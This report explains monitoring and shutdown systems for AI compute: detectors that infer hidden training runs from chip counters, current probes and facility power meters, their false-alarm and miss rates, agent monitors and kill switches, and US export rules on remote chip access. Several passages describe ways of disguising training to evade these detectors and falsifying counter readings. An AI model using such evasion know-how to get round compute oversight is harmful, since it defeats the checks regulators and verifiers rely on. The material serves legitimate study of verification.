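# Error rates and alert fatigue in monitoring and shutdown systems for AI compute

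## What is watched, what can be switched off, and the two kinds of error

AI compute means the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models, together with the data centres that hold those chips. Governments, cloud providers and AI companies have built or proposed systems that monitor how people use this hardware and can, in some cases, cut off that use. Each system is meant to detect some violation, such as an undeclared training run or cryptocurrency mining charged to someone else's account. It can make two kinds of error: raising an alarm over a user who has broken no rule, or missing a real violation.

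### Chips, runs and operation counts

An AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), does many simple multiplications at once. One chip is far too slow to train a leading model, so operators join thousands of them into a cluster with fast network links. In training, the cluster adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. In inference, chips run the finished model to produce answers. The same hardware does both jobs, so a verifier who learns only that the chips are busy cannot tell which one they are doing. This is a large part of the monitoring problem. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute in 2025 at a roughly even split between inference and research and development, which includes training.

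Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI hardware, lists an Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle as the largest known AI data centre, with computing power equal to roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, so the firm that could cut power to the chips often doesn't know what they are doing.

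Lawmakers have used a count of arithmetic operations to identify the biggest training runs. Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to reach the reporting threshold for models, and real clusters run well below that speed. A later order revoked this one on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). The EU's threshold is ten times lower and still in force. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act (European Commission), a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as having "high impact capabilities" unless shown otherwise, and so as posing systemic risk.

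Few models are this large. Epoch AI dates the first one above 10^26 operations, xAI's Grok-3, to February 2025, and projects from its trend line that there will be about 30 by the start of 2027. Such models are also hard to train in secret. According to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, training GPT-4 took around 25,000 older Nvidia chips and 90 to 100 days.

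No sensor measures the operation count directly, though. The total builds up over weeks, possibly across several sites, and a verifier has to infer it from the number of chips, the hours they ran and how heavily they were used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one method, called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier checks the register, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. An error in any part of this calculation carries through to the verifier's conclusion.

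### Who watches, and what they can stop

| Who watches | What they watch | What they can stop | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers | Tenants' accounts, for fraud and abuse | A project or a whole account | In operation |
| AI companies | Their own models and agents; customers' use | A request, a session, an agent, a customer's access | In operation, still under construction |
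| US export officials | Who buys advanced chips and who rents them from abroad | A sale, transfer or change of use without a licence | Law |
| US government, large runs | Training above 10^26 operations | Nothing; the order imposed a duty to report | Revoked in January 2025 |
| European Commission | Models trained with more than 10^25 operations | The operation count only classifies the model | Law |
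| US Department of Homeland Security | Serious incidents at the largest developers | A model, through an order to its developer | Bill in committee |
| Treaty verifiers | Declared sites, and signs of undeclared ones | Perhaps chips, if several parties agree | Proposed |

Cloud providers do this every day, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI policy. TechRadar's *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning* (2026) reported that Google Cloud acted against many accounts in May 2026 after a surge of abuse, particularly cryptocurrency mining.

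AI companies can be more selective about what they shut down. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes an AI monitor at OpenAI that reads the written reasoning of the company's agents and alerts staff when one seems to be doing something dangerous. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells a tool that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account. A strong AI system runs across many machines, so it has no single off switch.

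Governments have so far relied more on paperwork than on sensors. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The requirement can apply to chips installed long ago if the data centre changes which customers they serve, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Officials can withhold permission under this rule, but doing so does not switch off the chips.

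The US government has moved to voluntary arrangements for large models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order issued in June, invites developers to give the government early access to certain models and states that it does not create mandatory licensing. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, was still in a House committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

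Treaty verification exists only in proposals and experiments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides it into checking that declared work is what the operator says it is and checking that nobody is doing undeclared work at known or hidden sites. The evidence could come from security features inside chips, from network taps and electrical sensors attached to them, or from people (whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence services). Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect the chip-based and sensor-based methods to remain open to circumvention until research advances substantially. Scher and Thiergart judged the vast majority of the methods they surveyed to be years from use, though inspectors with access to a data centre could often make up for missing technology.

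Remotely shutting down individual chips is an older idea. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that stop working without a valid operating licence. Baker and colleagues are wary of combining verification with enforcement in this way, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

### From signal to shutdown

Most of these systems follow the same sequence, whatever they monitor: signal, score, threshold, alarm, human review, decision, shutdown. The first four steps are easiest to see in an experiment. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) obtained the signal by clamping a probe around the cable that feeds a single GPU and recording the current about 200,000 times a second.

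Software then split the recording into five-second windows, computed 25 features for each, and gave each window a score. The scoring model was trained only on recordings of declared work, meaning inference and idling, so a high score meant that the window looked unlike what the operator had declared. Kimpson set the threshold at the score that 95% of windows in separate recordings of declared work stayed below. Windows above the threshold were flagged, and the system raised an alarm only when at least three of five consecutive windows were flagged.

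(Lawmakers also call their limits of 10^25 and 10^26 operations thresholds. In what follows, "compute threshold" means a legal limit of that kind, and "threshold" alone means the cut-off on a monitor's score.)

Raising the threshold means that fewer compliant users trip it but more violations go undetected, and lowering it does the reverse. A better signal or scoring model can reduce both errors at once, which moving the threshold cannot do. Setting a threshold also doesn't guarantee the error rate its designer intended. Kimpson's rule allowed for 5% of declared windows to exceed the threshold, but on a different day only 0.6% of text-generation windows did. A shift between days could also push the rate above 5%.

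Human review of automated alerts can also fail. Pato Molina, technology chief of the Argentine fintech firm Belo, published the notice he received when Anthropic cut off more than 60 of the firm's accounts. According to the notice, as reported in NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*, automated systems had detected signals of a policy violation, a team had reviewed them to validate the finding, and Anthropic had therefore revoked access. Anthropic later restored access, and Molina concluded that the case was a false positive. If he is right, the human reviewers confirmed the automated system's mistake.

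The default at the decision step determines which error an unresolved alarm can cause. Axios reports that responders at OpenAI must pause the suspect activity unless they identify the alarm as false within 30 minutes. Under that rule, a false alarm that nobody clears in time becomes a false trip, an unnecessary shutdown. If the default were to let the activity continue, a true alarm that nobody read would become a miss. The last step can also fail if the machines keep running after someone orders a necessary shutdown.

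### Counting the errors

Take 1,000 training runs, of which 40 are violations, and give them to two monitors. All the counts are invented.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged (true alarms) | 38 | 20 |
| Violations not flagged (false negatives, or misses) | 2 | 20 |
| Compliant runs flagged (false positives, or false alarms) | 18 | 0 |
| Compliant runs not flagged | 942 | 960 |
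| Accuracy: share of all runs judged correctly | 98% | 98% |
| Detection rate: share of violations flagged | 95% | 50% |
| False-positive rate: share of compliant runs flagged | 1.9% per run | 0% per run |
| Precision: share of alarms that are true | 68% | 100% |

Both monitors are 98% accurate, a figure researchers report for real detectors of AI training. About one in three of Monitor A's alarms would be false, raised against a compliant operator. Monitor B would raise no false alarms but would miss half the violations. The accuracy figure doesn't reflect this difference because it combines both kinds of error, and because so many runs are compliant that even a monitor that never raised an alarm would score 96%.

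Regulators want to know a monitor's precision, but its manufacturer cannot specify a single figure because precision depends on the base rate, the share of monitored cases that are violations. If 4 of the 1,000 runs broke the rules instead of 40, Monitor A would still produce about 18 false alarms but at most 4 true ones.

A false-positive rate, for its part, means nothing until somebody says "per what". Kimpson's 0.6% is per window of five seconds. A day has 17,280 such windows, so a chip that generated text around the clock would have about a hundred of them flagged, every day, while doing exactly what its operator declared. The rule of three windows in five removes nearly all of these. Run as a continuous monitor, the same detector raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That sounds quiet. But if each chip at a site of 1,000 had its own monitor with that rate, the verifier would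 receive some 2,700 false alarms a day. (One alarm is a thin basis for the multiplication, and the true rate could be several times higher or lower.)

Even a count of alarms per hour can be misleading, because it leaves out how long each alarm lasts. Kimpson also tested a version of the monitor built without any data from idle chips. On the idle recordings, it started only four alarms, compared with one for the working version, but those four covered 99.97% of the idle time. The experiment therefore measures both how often false alarms start and how much of the time one is on.

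### Who pays for each error

False alarms harm the customer first. On 19 May 2026, an automated action by Google Cloud suspended the account of Railway, a company that hosts software for about three million users. Railway's *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) calls the suspension incorrect and times it at 22:20, with access restored at 22:29. Its log shows the first failures at 22:10, so the suspension may have lasted longer than nine minutes. The outage lasted about eight hours. Restoring access to the account did not restart the disks, servers or network, and each had to be recovered separately. Customers whose software ran on other clouds also lost service, because Railway's directory of where to find that software was on Google's machines. Railway reports that it received no warning, but TechRadar learned that Google had warned affected users.

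Google had the same problem in 2018, when it suspended a customer whose dashboard monitored hundreds of wind turbines and threatened to delete the project unless the customer resolved the matter within three business days. After the complaint spread, Google promised a second human review before suspending many of its users and ended automatic fraud suspensions for some established customers, according to 9to5Google's *Google Cloud establishes new polices to prevent & delay suspensions, increasing support* (2018). Those promises concerned fraud, so they may not have applied to the 2026 action, which was aimed at other abuse.

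Misses harm the public or, under a treaty, the states that complied, and usually nobody notices a miss when it happens. The verifier therefore gets complaints only about wrongful suspensions, which companies report within minutes, with a log of the damage. A verifier who responds only to complaints will keep raising the threshold, even if that means missing more training runs.

False alarms take up reviewers' time and attention, since each needs about as much checking as a true alarm, and sometimes more. They also damage the verifier's credibility. A government that has wrongly accused a compliant operator several times will find its next accusation harder to press, even when it is correct, and a real violator can point to the earlier mistakes in its own defence.

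## Recognising AI training from chip readings and electrical power

A verifier's rates of false accusations and misses depend first on the sensor. In 2026 researchers tested three kinds, at increasing distances from the chip: counters on the card itself, a probe on the cable that powers it, and a power meter for a whole facility. All three produced impressive headline figures, but these are hard to compare because the researchers scored recordings of different lengths, on different hardware, against different samples of compliant work.

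### Why training leaves a physical trace

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a forward pass, the chip runs tokens through the model's weights to produce an output. Inference consists only of forward passes. Training adds a backward pass, in which the chip calculates how each weight should change to reduce the model's error, and an optimiser update, which changes the weights. The backward pass needs about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes about three times the computation of running inference on it. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) argue in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that an operator can shift the energy used for this extra computation to other times, but cannot eliminate it without giving up the weight updates.

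Training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, but a verifier outside the machine can't identify training from this ratio alone because it has no count of the tokens. A chip running inference on three times as much text does about as much work as one that is training. Detectors therefore rely heavily on how power and activity vary over time.

On a single card, the optimiser update stands out because the current briefly becomes quieter. The update's speed depends on how fast the card can move weights in and out of memory, so the arithmetic units have little to do. Power across many cards follows a slower and much larger pattern. The chips in a big training run work in lockstep. Each processes its own share of the data, then all exchange results before the next iteration starts. Their power use is high while they compute and drops while they exchange results.

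Engineers know this pattern well because it causes problems for the electricity grid. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) reports measurements from eight servers training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Power followed a square wave, with regular drops on all eight. Large clusters may shed 80 to 95% of their load in fractions of a second, every few seconds, according to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing such swings. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) puts the typical rhythm near one cycle per second, with computing taking up 55 to 80% of each cycle.

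Inference usually has no such shared rhythm. In its first phase, prompt processing, the model reads many tokens of the user's text at once, which takes heavy arithmetic. In the second, text generation, it writes the answer one token at a time, and memory speed limits how fast it runs. Servers keep adding and dropping users' requests, so the total load fluctuates irregularly. Prompt processing is the phase most likely to cause false alarms because it is the same kind of computation as the forward half of a training step.

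### Nine counters on the chip

Nvidia's GPUs have built-in counters that software can read without measurably slowing the card. Rahman and Tajdari read nine of them once a second: how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and memory, and the data flowing to and from the host computer. None of these reveals a model's weights or training data, which matters to any company that would have to accept the monitoring.

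The power readings are rough. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang and Adámek, 2023) tested over 70 Nvidia GPUs and found that the built-in sensor on the A100 and H100 samples only 25% of the running time. *PowerSensor3* (2025) reports a refresh rate of about ten readings a second, and adds that a 2023 driver update gave users instantaneous values where they had mostly got averages before. This doesn't seem to have been a serious problem. Rahman and Tajdari compared a desktop machine's chip power counter with a smart plug at the wall, and found that for ordinary workloads the plug's reading rose by 0.97 watts for every watt the chip reported.

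The software cuts the readings into 30-second windows and computes 166 features for each. Most are plain statistics, 13 for each counter, such as the mean and the spread. The others describe change over time, such as whether the pattern of power draw repeats at regular intervals or how quickly memory use climbs and levels off. A random forest then classifies the window. It consists of 400 decision trees, each fitted to a different random sample of the examples, and combines their answers into a probability of training. The version meant for deployment uses two forests in sequence. The first separates AI work from everything else, and the second separates training from inference. The second uses no absolute levels, such as average watts, to keep it from relying on how much power a particular card or model draws.

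Static measurements would not have been enough to distinguish training from other workloads. In a separate test, Rahman and Tajdari looked at how much arithmetic a chip does per byte it fetches from memory, a standard way to characterise a workload. Of 286 configurations that involved no training, 101 fell inside the range typical of training, and one form of prompt processing matched that range almost exactly.

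The detector was fitted and tested on 1,404 runs, about 117 GPU-hours in all, on nine GPU models ranging from a laptop card to Nvidia's B200. The runs comprised 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 others, including physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle cards. Each round of testing fitted the detector's forest classifier on four fifths of the runs and scored it on the rest, keeping all windows from a run together so that no run appeared in both sets. Accuracy was 98.2%, with a per-window detection rate of 98.9% and false-positive rate of 3.06%. Results were almost as good with five-second windows.

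Rahman and Tajdari present these rates as a baseline for undisguised work, but they cover 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, and 421 of the runs were attempts at disguise. The rates for ordinary work alone could therefore be better, and elsewhere the paper reports 100% accuracy on new undisguised runs. The reported precision of 97.4%, however, would be lower among compliant operators. Together with the other two rates, it implies that a little over half of the windows were training, a much higher base rate than a verifier would expect among such operators.

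Rahman and Tajdari also attacked their own detector in five rounds, using 20 families of disguise. A forest fitted only on ordinary work caught anywhere from none to all of the disguised runs, depending on the family. Once fitted with examples of a family, it caught every run of that kind. To test it against unfamiliar disguises, they withheld each family from the fitting data in turn. Average accuracy on the withheld families was 95.2%, excluding two that they designed with access to the detector's internals. The detection rates for those two were 87% and 43%. The detector caught at least 99.6% of disguised runs spread across several GPUs, though these tests used machines with no more than eight GPUs.

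All of this assumes that the reported counter readings are genuine. An operator who owns the machine controls the software that reports them and could falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say their result holds only with three hardware protections: a tamper-resistant path from the counters to the monitor, a signature on the readings in transit, and a check at start-up that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. A cloud provider monitoring a tenant faces less risk of false readings than a treaty verifier does, because the tenant doesn't control the host machine.

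### A current probe on one card

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided the operator's software by measuring from outside. They clamped a current probe around the supply cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time. The probe responds only to changes in current, so it can't measure a steady level. Kimpson later used the same set-up, at a lower sampling rate, for his test of declared work.

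The dataset contains 930 recordings, ten of each workload. The workloads were inference and three variants of training for each of 17 families of open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, plus 25 jobs with no AI model, such as sorting, matrix multiplication and leaving the card idle. The model was loaded afresh for every recording, and the training runs were arranged so that every five-second recording contained at least one complete optimiser update. This makes detection easier, since a window that falls between two updates would contain fewer signs of training.

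The software computes 30 features from each recording. None of them depends on the absolute size of the signal. Twenty-two describe how the signal's power is spread over frequencies, from slow swings to fast ripple. The other eight describe its shape over time, such as how often it goes quiet and how regularly it repeats. Two random forests then classify the work, first as AI or not and then as training or not, in the same order as in Rahman and Tajdari's detector.

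The forests were 97% accurate on model families they had not been trained on. The other main result is a macro-averaged F1 score of 0.955. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, and macro-averaging gives training, inference and other work equal weight even though training made up more than half the recordings.

For an AI company that has promised to run only inference, the most important number is the false-positive rate. Gargiulo and Kulp don't report an overall rate, and it can't be calculated from the reported accuracy and average F1. At the unrounded accuracy of 96.6%, the detector misjudged about 32 of the 930 recordings. If all 32 were inference mistaken for training, the false-positive rate on inference would be 19% per recording. If half were training mistaken for inference, it would be 9%. The average F1 would be about 0.96 in both cases.

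The probe could be much cheaper than the one Gargiulo and Kulp used. When they kept only one in every 256 readings, accuracy fell only to 95%, because nearly all of the useful signal lies below 20,000 cycles per second. The forward pass, backward pass and optimiser update differ most clearly below 200 cycles per second.

They tried four disguises and recorded 680 more traces. A detector fitted only on honest recordings caught 94 to 100% of ordinary training but 30 to 74% of training under the hardest disguise. These ranges are 95% intervals over the 17 model families. After they added examples of the other three disguises, the detection rate rose to between 48 and 88% for the hardest disguise and was at least 99% for the others. An extra test, which searches for the brief dip during a weight update, raised the rate for the hardest disguise to at least 98%. They set this test's cut-off to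 add no false alarms on the honest recordings used for calibration, but on other honest recordings it raised the false alarm rate by 0.6 and 2.5 percentage points in two of the three versions they tried. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69%.

### One meter for a whole facility

A treaty verifier is unlikely to get a probe onto every card. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines what a single power meter could detect at the rack or at the facility's input, taking 20 readings a second. At that distance, the fine detail of an optimiser update is no longer visible, but the readings still show power rising and falling about once a second as the chips work in sync.

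Training produces a repeating pattern in power draw, with one cycle per iteration, but the frequency of that pattern drifts. Every iteration waits for the slowest chip, so one overheating GPU or congested link can slow an entire run for seconds to hours. A simple test that looks for a sharp peak at one frequency caught 98% of simulated training runs when the frequency was steady. The detection rate fell to 59% when the frequency drifted by about 0.1 cycles per second, and to 23% at 0.4.

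Kimpson and colleagues therefore took a method from passive sonar and gravitational-wave searches, where analysts also have to follow a faint tone as its pitch drifts. The software divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame, it measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. The contrast L(j, k) is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the strength at frequency k in frame j and the median strength for that frame. A contrast of zero means the strength equals the median, and 0.7 means it is about twice the median.

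The software then looks for a path through this grid, with one frequency per frame, that collects as much contrast as possible without jumping about. The score is

V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(j, k(j)) − λ Σ |k(j) − k(j−1)| ]

Here N is the number of frames, k(j) is the frequency that the path occupies in frame j, and the maximum is taken over all possible paths. The second sum counts the frequency steps the path moves between consecutive frames, and λ, set to 1, is the penalty for each step. V is therefore the average contrast along the best path, minus a penalty for changes in frequency. The Viterbi algorithm, a standard technique, finds the best of the 23³⁶ possible paths without trying them all.

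A drifting beat still scores high, because the path can bend to follow it and the contrast outweighs the penalty for the path's steps. Irregular fluctuation scores low, because its peaks jump around too much for a smooth path to follow. The score comes from the best available path, so even irregular fluctuation scores above zero. One simulated recording of inference scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91, which 1% of compliant recordings exceeded. If the path stays at one frequency, a score of 0.91 means that frequency is about two and a half times as strong as the median.

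At that threshold, the tracker had a false-positive rate of 1% per five-minute window. It detected every run with a drift of up to 0.4 cycles per second, 99% at 0.8 and 96% at 1.5. Eight small training and fine-tuning jobs ran in the background of every recording, including the compliant ones, and used a tenth of the peak power, so the tracker had to distinguish one dominant run from smaller ones.

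The result depends on the speed of the meter. At two readings a second or more the tracker works, but at one reading a second the detection rate falls to 33%. A meter has to take at least two readings per cycle to record an oscillation faithfully, and a beat near one cycle per second breaks that rule if the meter reads once a second. Averaging does similar damage. A meter that takes 20 readings a second but averages each over the previous full second cancels the highs against the lows, and detection drops to 32%. (Rahman and Tajdari's chip counters also run at one reading a second. Their detector presumably gets by on slower changes, and on memory and temperature, which a facility meter doesn't measure.)

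Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of disguising training at 46 settings, and the tracker caught at least 95% of windows in 43 of them. A later variant, the strongest disguise they found, cut detection to 27% of windows. In a small experiment, training with this disguise took 93% more compute to reach the same result. A test that accumulates evidence over a whole day, discussed below with false alarms, recovers most of the lost detection.

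Every power trace behind these detection rates was simulated. Ko and Zhu built the training half of the model with parameters from published measurements, but could not test it quantitatively against real facilities because operators keep their measurements private. The inference half has weaker support, because Kimpson and colleagues built it from descriptions of how servers schedule requests. They chose fluctuations large enough to make inference a noisy background. The 1% is therefore how often simulated inference trips the threshold, and nobody yet knows the figure for a real site. The simulated task may also be easier than the real one, since an idealised detector given the average frequency content of both classes separated them without error.

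Measurements on one card can't provide the missing evidence. On a single A100, the beat in power draw was only a few watts out of about 370, because the card had no others to wait for. Testing this requires a real multi-GPU run with an external meter, which Kimpson and colleagues plan but don't yet have the equipment for.

Real facilities may also contain equipment that smooths the power swings to help the grid, not to hide training. In the simulation, a filter that removed at least 90% of the fluctuation around 1.0 to 1.2 cycles per second cut the detection rate to between 45% and 63%. Energy storage large enough to smooth the load completely would erase the signal at that meter, so the verifier would need another meter between the storage and the chips.

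| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Nine counters on the chip | Current probe on one card's supply | One power meter for a facility |
| Readings per second | 1 | 10 million | 20 |
| What gets scored | 30-second window | 5-second recording | 5-minute window |
| Test data | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 930 recordings on one H200 | 200 simulated traces of each class |
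| Accuracy | 98.2% per window | 97% per recording | Not reported |
| Detection rate, main test | 98.9% per window | 94–100% per recording | 96–100% per window |
| False-positive rate | 3.06% per window | Not reported | 1% per window, set in advance |
| Detection rate, hardest disguise | 43% | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra test | 27% |
| Main condition | Nobody falsifies the counters | The verifier can attach and guard a probe | Real sites resemble the simulation |

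### Innocent work that looks like training

A false-positive rate holds only for the mix of compliant work that the researchers tested. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five workloads that train no model and scored them with three decision rules, each of which separated ordinary inference from training perfectly. With the false-positive rate on ordinary inference set at 1%, each rule flagged each of the five workloads as training in at least 97% of traces.

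A compliant site might well run some of the five, including a scientific program that repeats a heavy calculation in a regular cycle and inference whose requests arrive in regular bursts. Kimpson and colleagues expect similar trouble from offline batch inference, such as running a model over a large set of test questions, and from groups of servers that only process prompts, because both repeat the same heavy step in unison.

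The hardware itself can also produce a rhythmic load. In real recordings from a single A100, Kimpson and colleagues found a rhythm at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second, inside the band that their tracker searches. The card's own power controller produced it whenever the load varied. This rhythm should matter less at a large site, because the controllers on separate cards are not synchronised. Their combined rhythm grows only with the square root of the number of cards, while the rhythm of synchronised training grows in proportion to the number of cards. At 10,000 cards, the controllers' rhythm would be 100 times weaker relative to training than on one card.

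A better classifier cannot distinguish two loads that produce the same power trace, because any detector that works from the trace will flag them equally often. One of the five simulated loads, for example, carries out every step of training and then discards the weight update. An alarm from a power meter shows that something with the schedule of training is running, and the verifier has to find out by other means what it is. Gravitational-wave observatories keep a list of the known rhythms of their own instruments and discard candidate signals that match. Kimpson and colleagues suggest a similar list for each facility, though compiling it would require access to the hardware.

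Prompt processing is a difficult case for probes on individual cards. In his separate study of declared work, Kimpson refitted two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's detector on their published recordings and ran them on his own. The version hardened against disguise caught all three of his runs in which training shared a card with declared inference, but it also flagged 100% of the windows in which the card was only processing prompts. The plain version flagged just 2.4% of those windows but missed one of the three hidden runs completely.

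Kimpson's copy of the detector was imperfect. It reached 91% accuracy on Gargiulo and Kulp's own recordings, compared with their 97%, and the two laboratories' signals passed through different filters. The result is still worrying because prompt processing wasn't a new kind of work for this detector, as it makes up all of the inference in Gargiulo and Kulp's data. The differences were the model, a small one with 168 million parameters, and the details of the recording.

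In the same test, the hardened version flagged no text generation but all prompt processing. With five times as much text generation as prompt processing, its average false-positive rate would be 16.7% per window. An operator would see no false alarms on a cluster that only generates text, though, and constant ones on a cluster dedicated to prompt processing. Rahman and Tajdari's 3.06% is also an average over many workloads, and the rates for individual workloads could vary just as much.

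One way to avoid this problem is to compare the signal with recordings of what the operator has declared, as Kimpson does, instead of with a general idea of training. This approach has its own failures, which a later section discusses.

### Unfamiliar hardware and unfamiliar work

New chips come out faster than anyone can collect thousands of recordings on them, so a detector that works only on familiar hardware would soon be out of date. The evidence that detectors can work on unfamiliar chips is fairly encouraging. Rahman and Tajdari left out each of their nine GPU models in turn, fitted the detector on the other eight, and tested it on the missing one. Accuracy was 100% for eight of the nine models. For the ninth, the B200, the paper gives 99.4% in one place and 99.8% in another.

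The detector seems to work because it was fitted on varied examples. A version fitted on only one GPU model still scored above 90% when moved from one data-centre card to another. But it often got fewer than half of the windows right when moved from a consumer card to a data-centre card, which is worse than guessing.

However, the eight remaining cards probably ran many of the same programs as the missing one, so this test used unfamiliar hardware but not unfamiliar workloads. Rahman and Tajdari also tested the detector on unfamiliar workloads from cards it had been fitted on. Accuracy stayed at 100% on the two A100 models but was lower on the other seven cards, falling to 95% on the laptop GPU. Kimpson's results also suggest that new hardware is not the only source of error. He fitted another detector of Gargiulo and Kulp's design to 300 new recordings from his own card, made with his own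 probe, and it too flagged every window of prompt processing, even though neither the hardware nor the probe had changed.

Nobody has tried any of the three detectors on chips from other makers. Rahman and Tajdari list AMD and Huawei GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium among the gaps, and these chips have different counters. Their largest machine had eight GPUs, and both probe studies used one.

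### Training that looks like inference

Unfamiliar work can cause misses as well as false alarms. The most important example is reinforcement learning, now an ordinary part of building a model. The model writes many answers to a problem, a scoring system rewards the good ones, and the operator updates the weights accordingly. Writing the answers is physically the same as inference. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it took up 49% of the time in each training step, and 58% when the model reasoned at greater length.

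Operators can also run inference and training on different chips. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop the Olmo 3 language models, found that the chips generating answers drew about 600 watts each, close to their peak. The chips updating the model's weights drew only 130 to 220 watts and looked half idle, because they spent much of their time waiting for those answers.

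None of the three studies lists reinforcement learning among the workloads it tested. A probe on a chip that generates answers during reinforcement learning would correctly record inference, even though the chip is part of a training run. A facility meter would also register mostly inference, plus any rhythm added by the model updates, the strength of which has not been measured at scale. There is no published figure for how often any of these detectors would miss such a job, even if the operator made no attempt to disguise it.

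## Checks on who is renting chips and where the chips are

Export controls depend on who the customer is, so sensors on chips and cables can't enforce them. A chip gives the same readings whether it trains a model for a banned customer or a permitted one. Officials and cloud providers rely instead on information such as names, ownership papers and network delays. Most errors in these checks come from missing or misleading information, so a better classifier would do little to reduce them.

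### What the remote-access rule makes providers find out

Until recently, a company based in China could apparently rent time in another country on the most advanced American AI chips, which it could not lawfully buy. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of these chips as data centres there served Chinese demand. To close this route, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, issued the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

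Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that serves certain foreign companies on a large scale. These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the threshold for this scale as "more than 12,000,000 'aggregate TPP'". TPP, or total processing performance, is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power, and the aggregate is the sum over all the chips that serve these companies.

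The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which credits TechCrunch for the figure. An H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, so 750 of them would need more than four years to reach 10^26 operations. The rule therefore applies to many customers too small to train a leading model in any useful time, and suppliers have to check them all.

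A provider can't tell whether it is over the limit without knowing who its customer's ultimate parent is, where that parent is headquartered, and whether the customer is passing the computing power to someone else. The last point matters because the rule also covers customers that train or supply models for restricted companies, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. The provider must also add up what the same companies rent at "linked data centers", separate sites that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole". One exemption depends on the type of computation. Data centres that serve restricted companies only with commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, need no licence, but the exemption doesn't cover systems that generate new content.

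According to WilmerHale, BIS presumes that an exporter knew of a violation if a foreign data centre declines or is "unable to provide" enough information. A data centre that can't answer because of a confidentiality clause could look the same to its supplier as one that is hiding something.

Data centres that already serve restricted companies above the limit have 90 days from the effective date, or until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. BIS will review applications case by case, as Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) reports.

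### False hits and front companies

Cloud providers already collect customers' names, billing addresses, card details, internet addresses, device identifiers and times of access, according to *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026). A provider can compare these details with government lists of restricted companies and with registers that show who owns each company.

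Comparing names produces false hits because unrelated companies share names and a Chinese or Russian name can have several spellings in the Latin alphabet. Software that accepts near matches will find more restricted companies but also flag more innocent ones with similar names. Setting the threshold on a sensor's score involves the same trade-off.

The red flags that BIS lists for exporters have a similar weakness, because a three-month-old start-up may show the same signs as a front company. They include a customer with little or no online presence, a residential address given as the only place where a large order of chips will be used, and a website whose English version differs suspiciously from the original.

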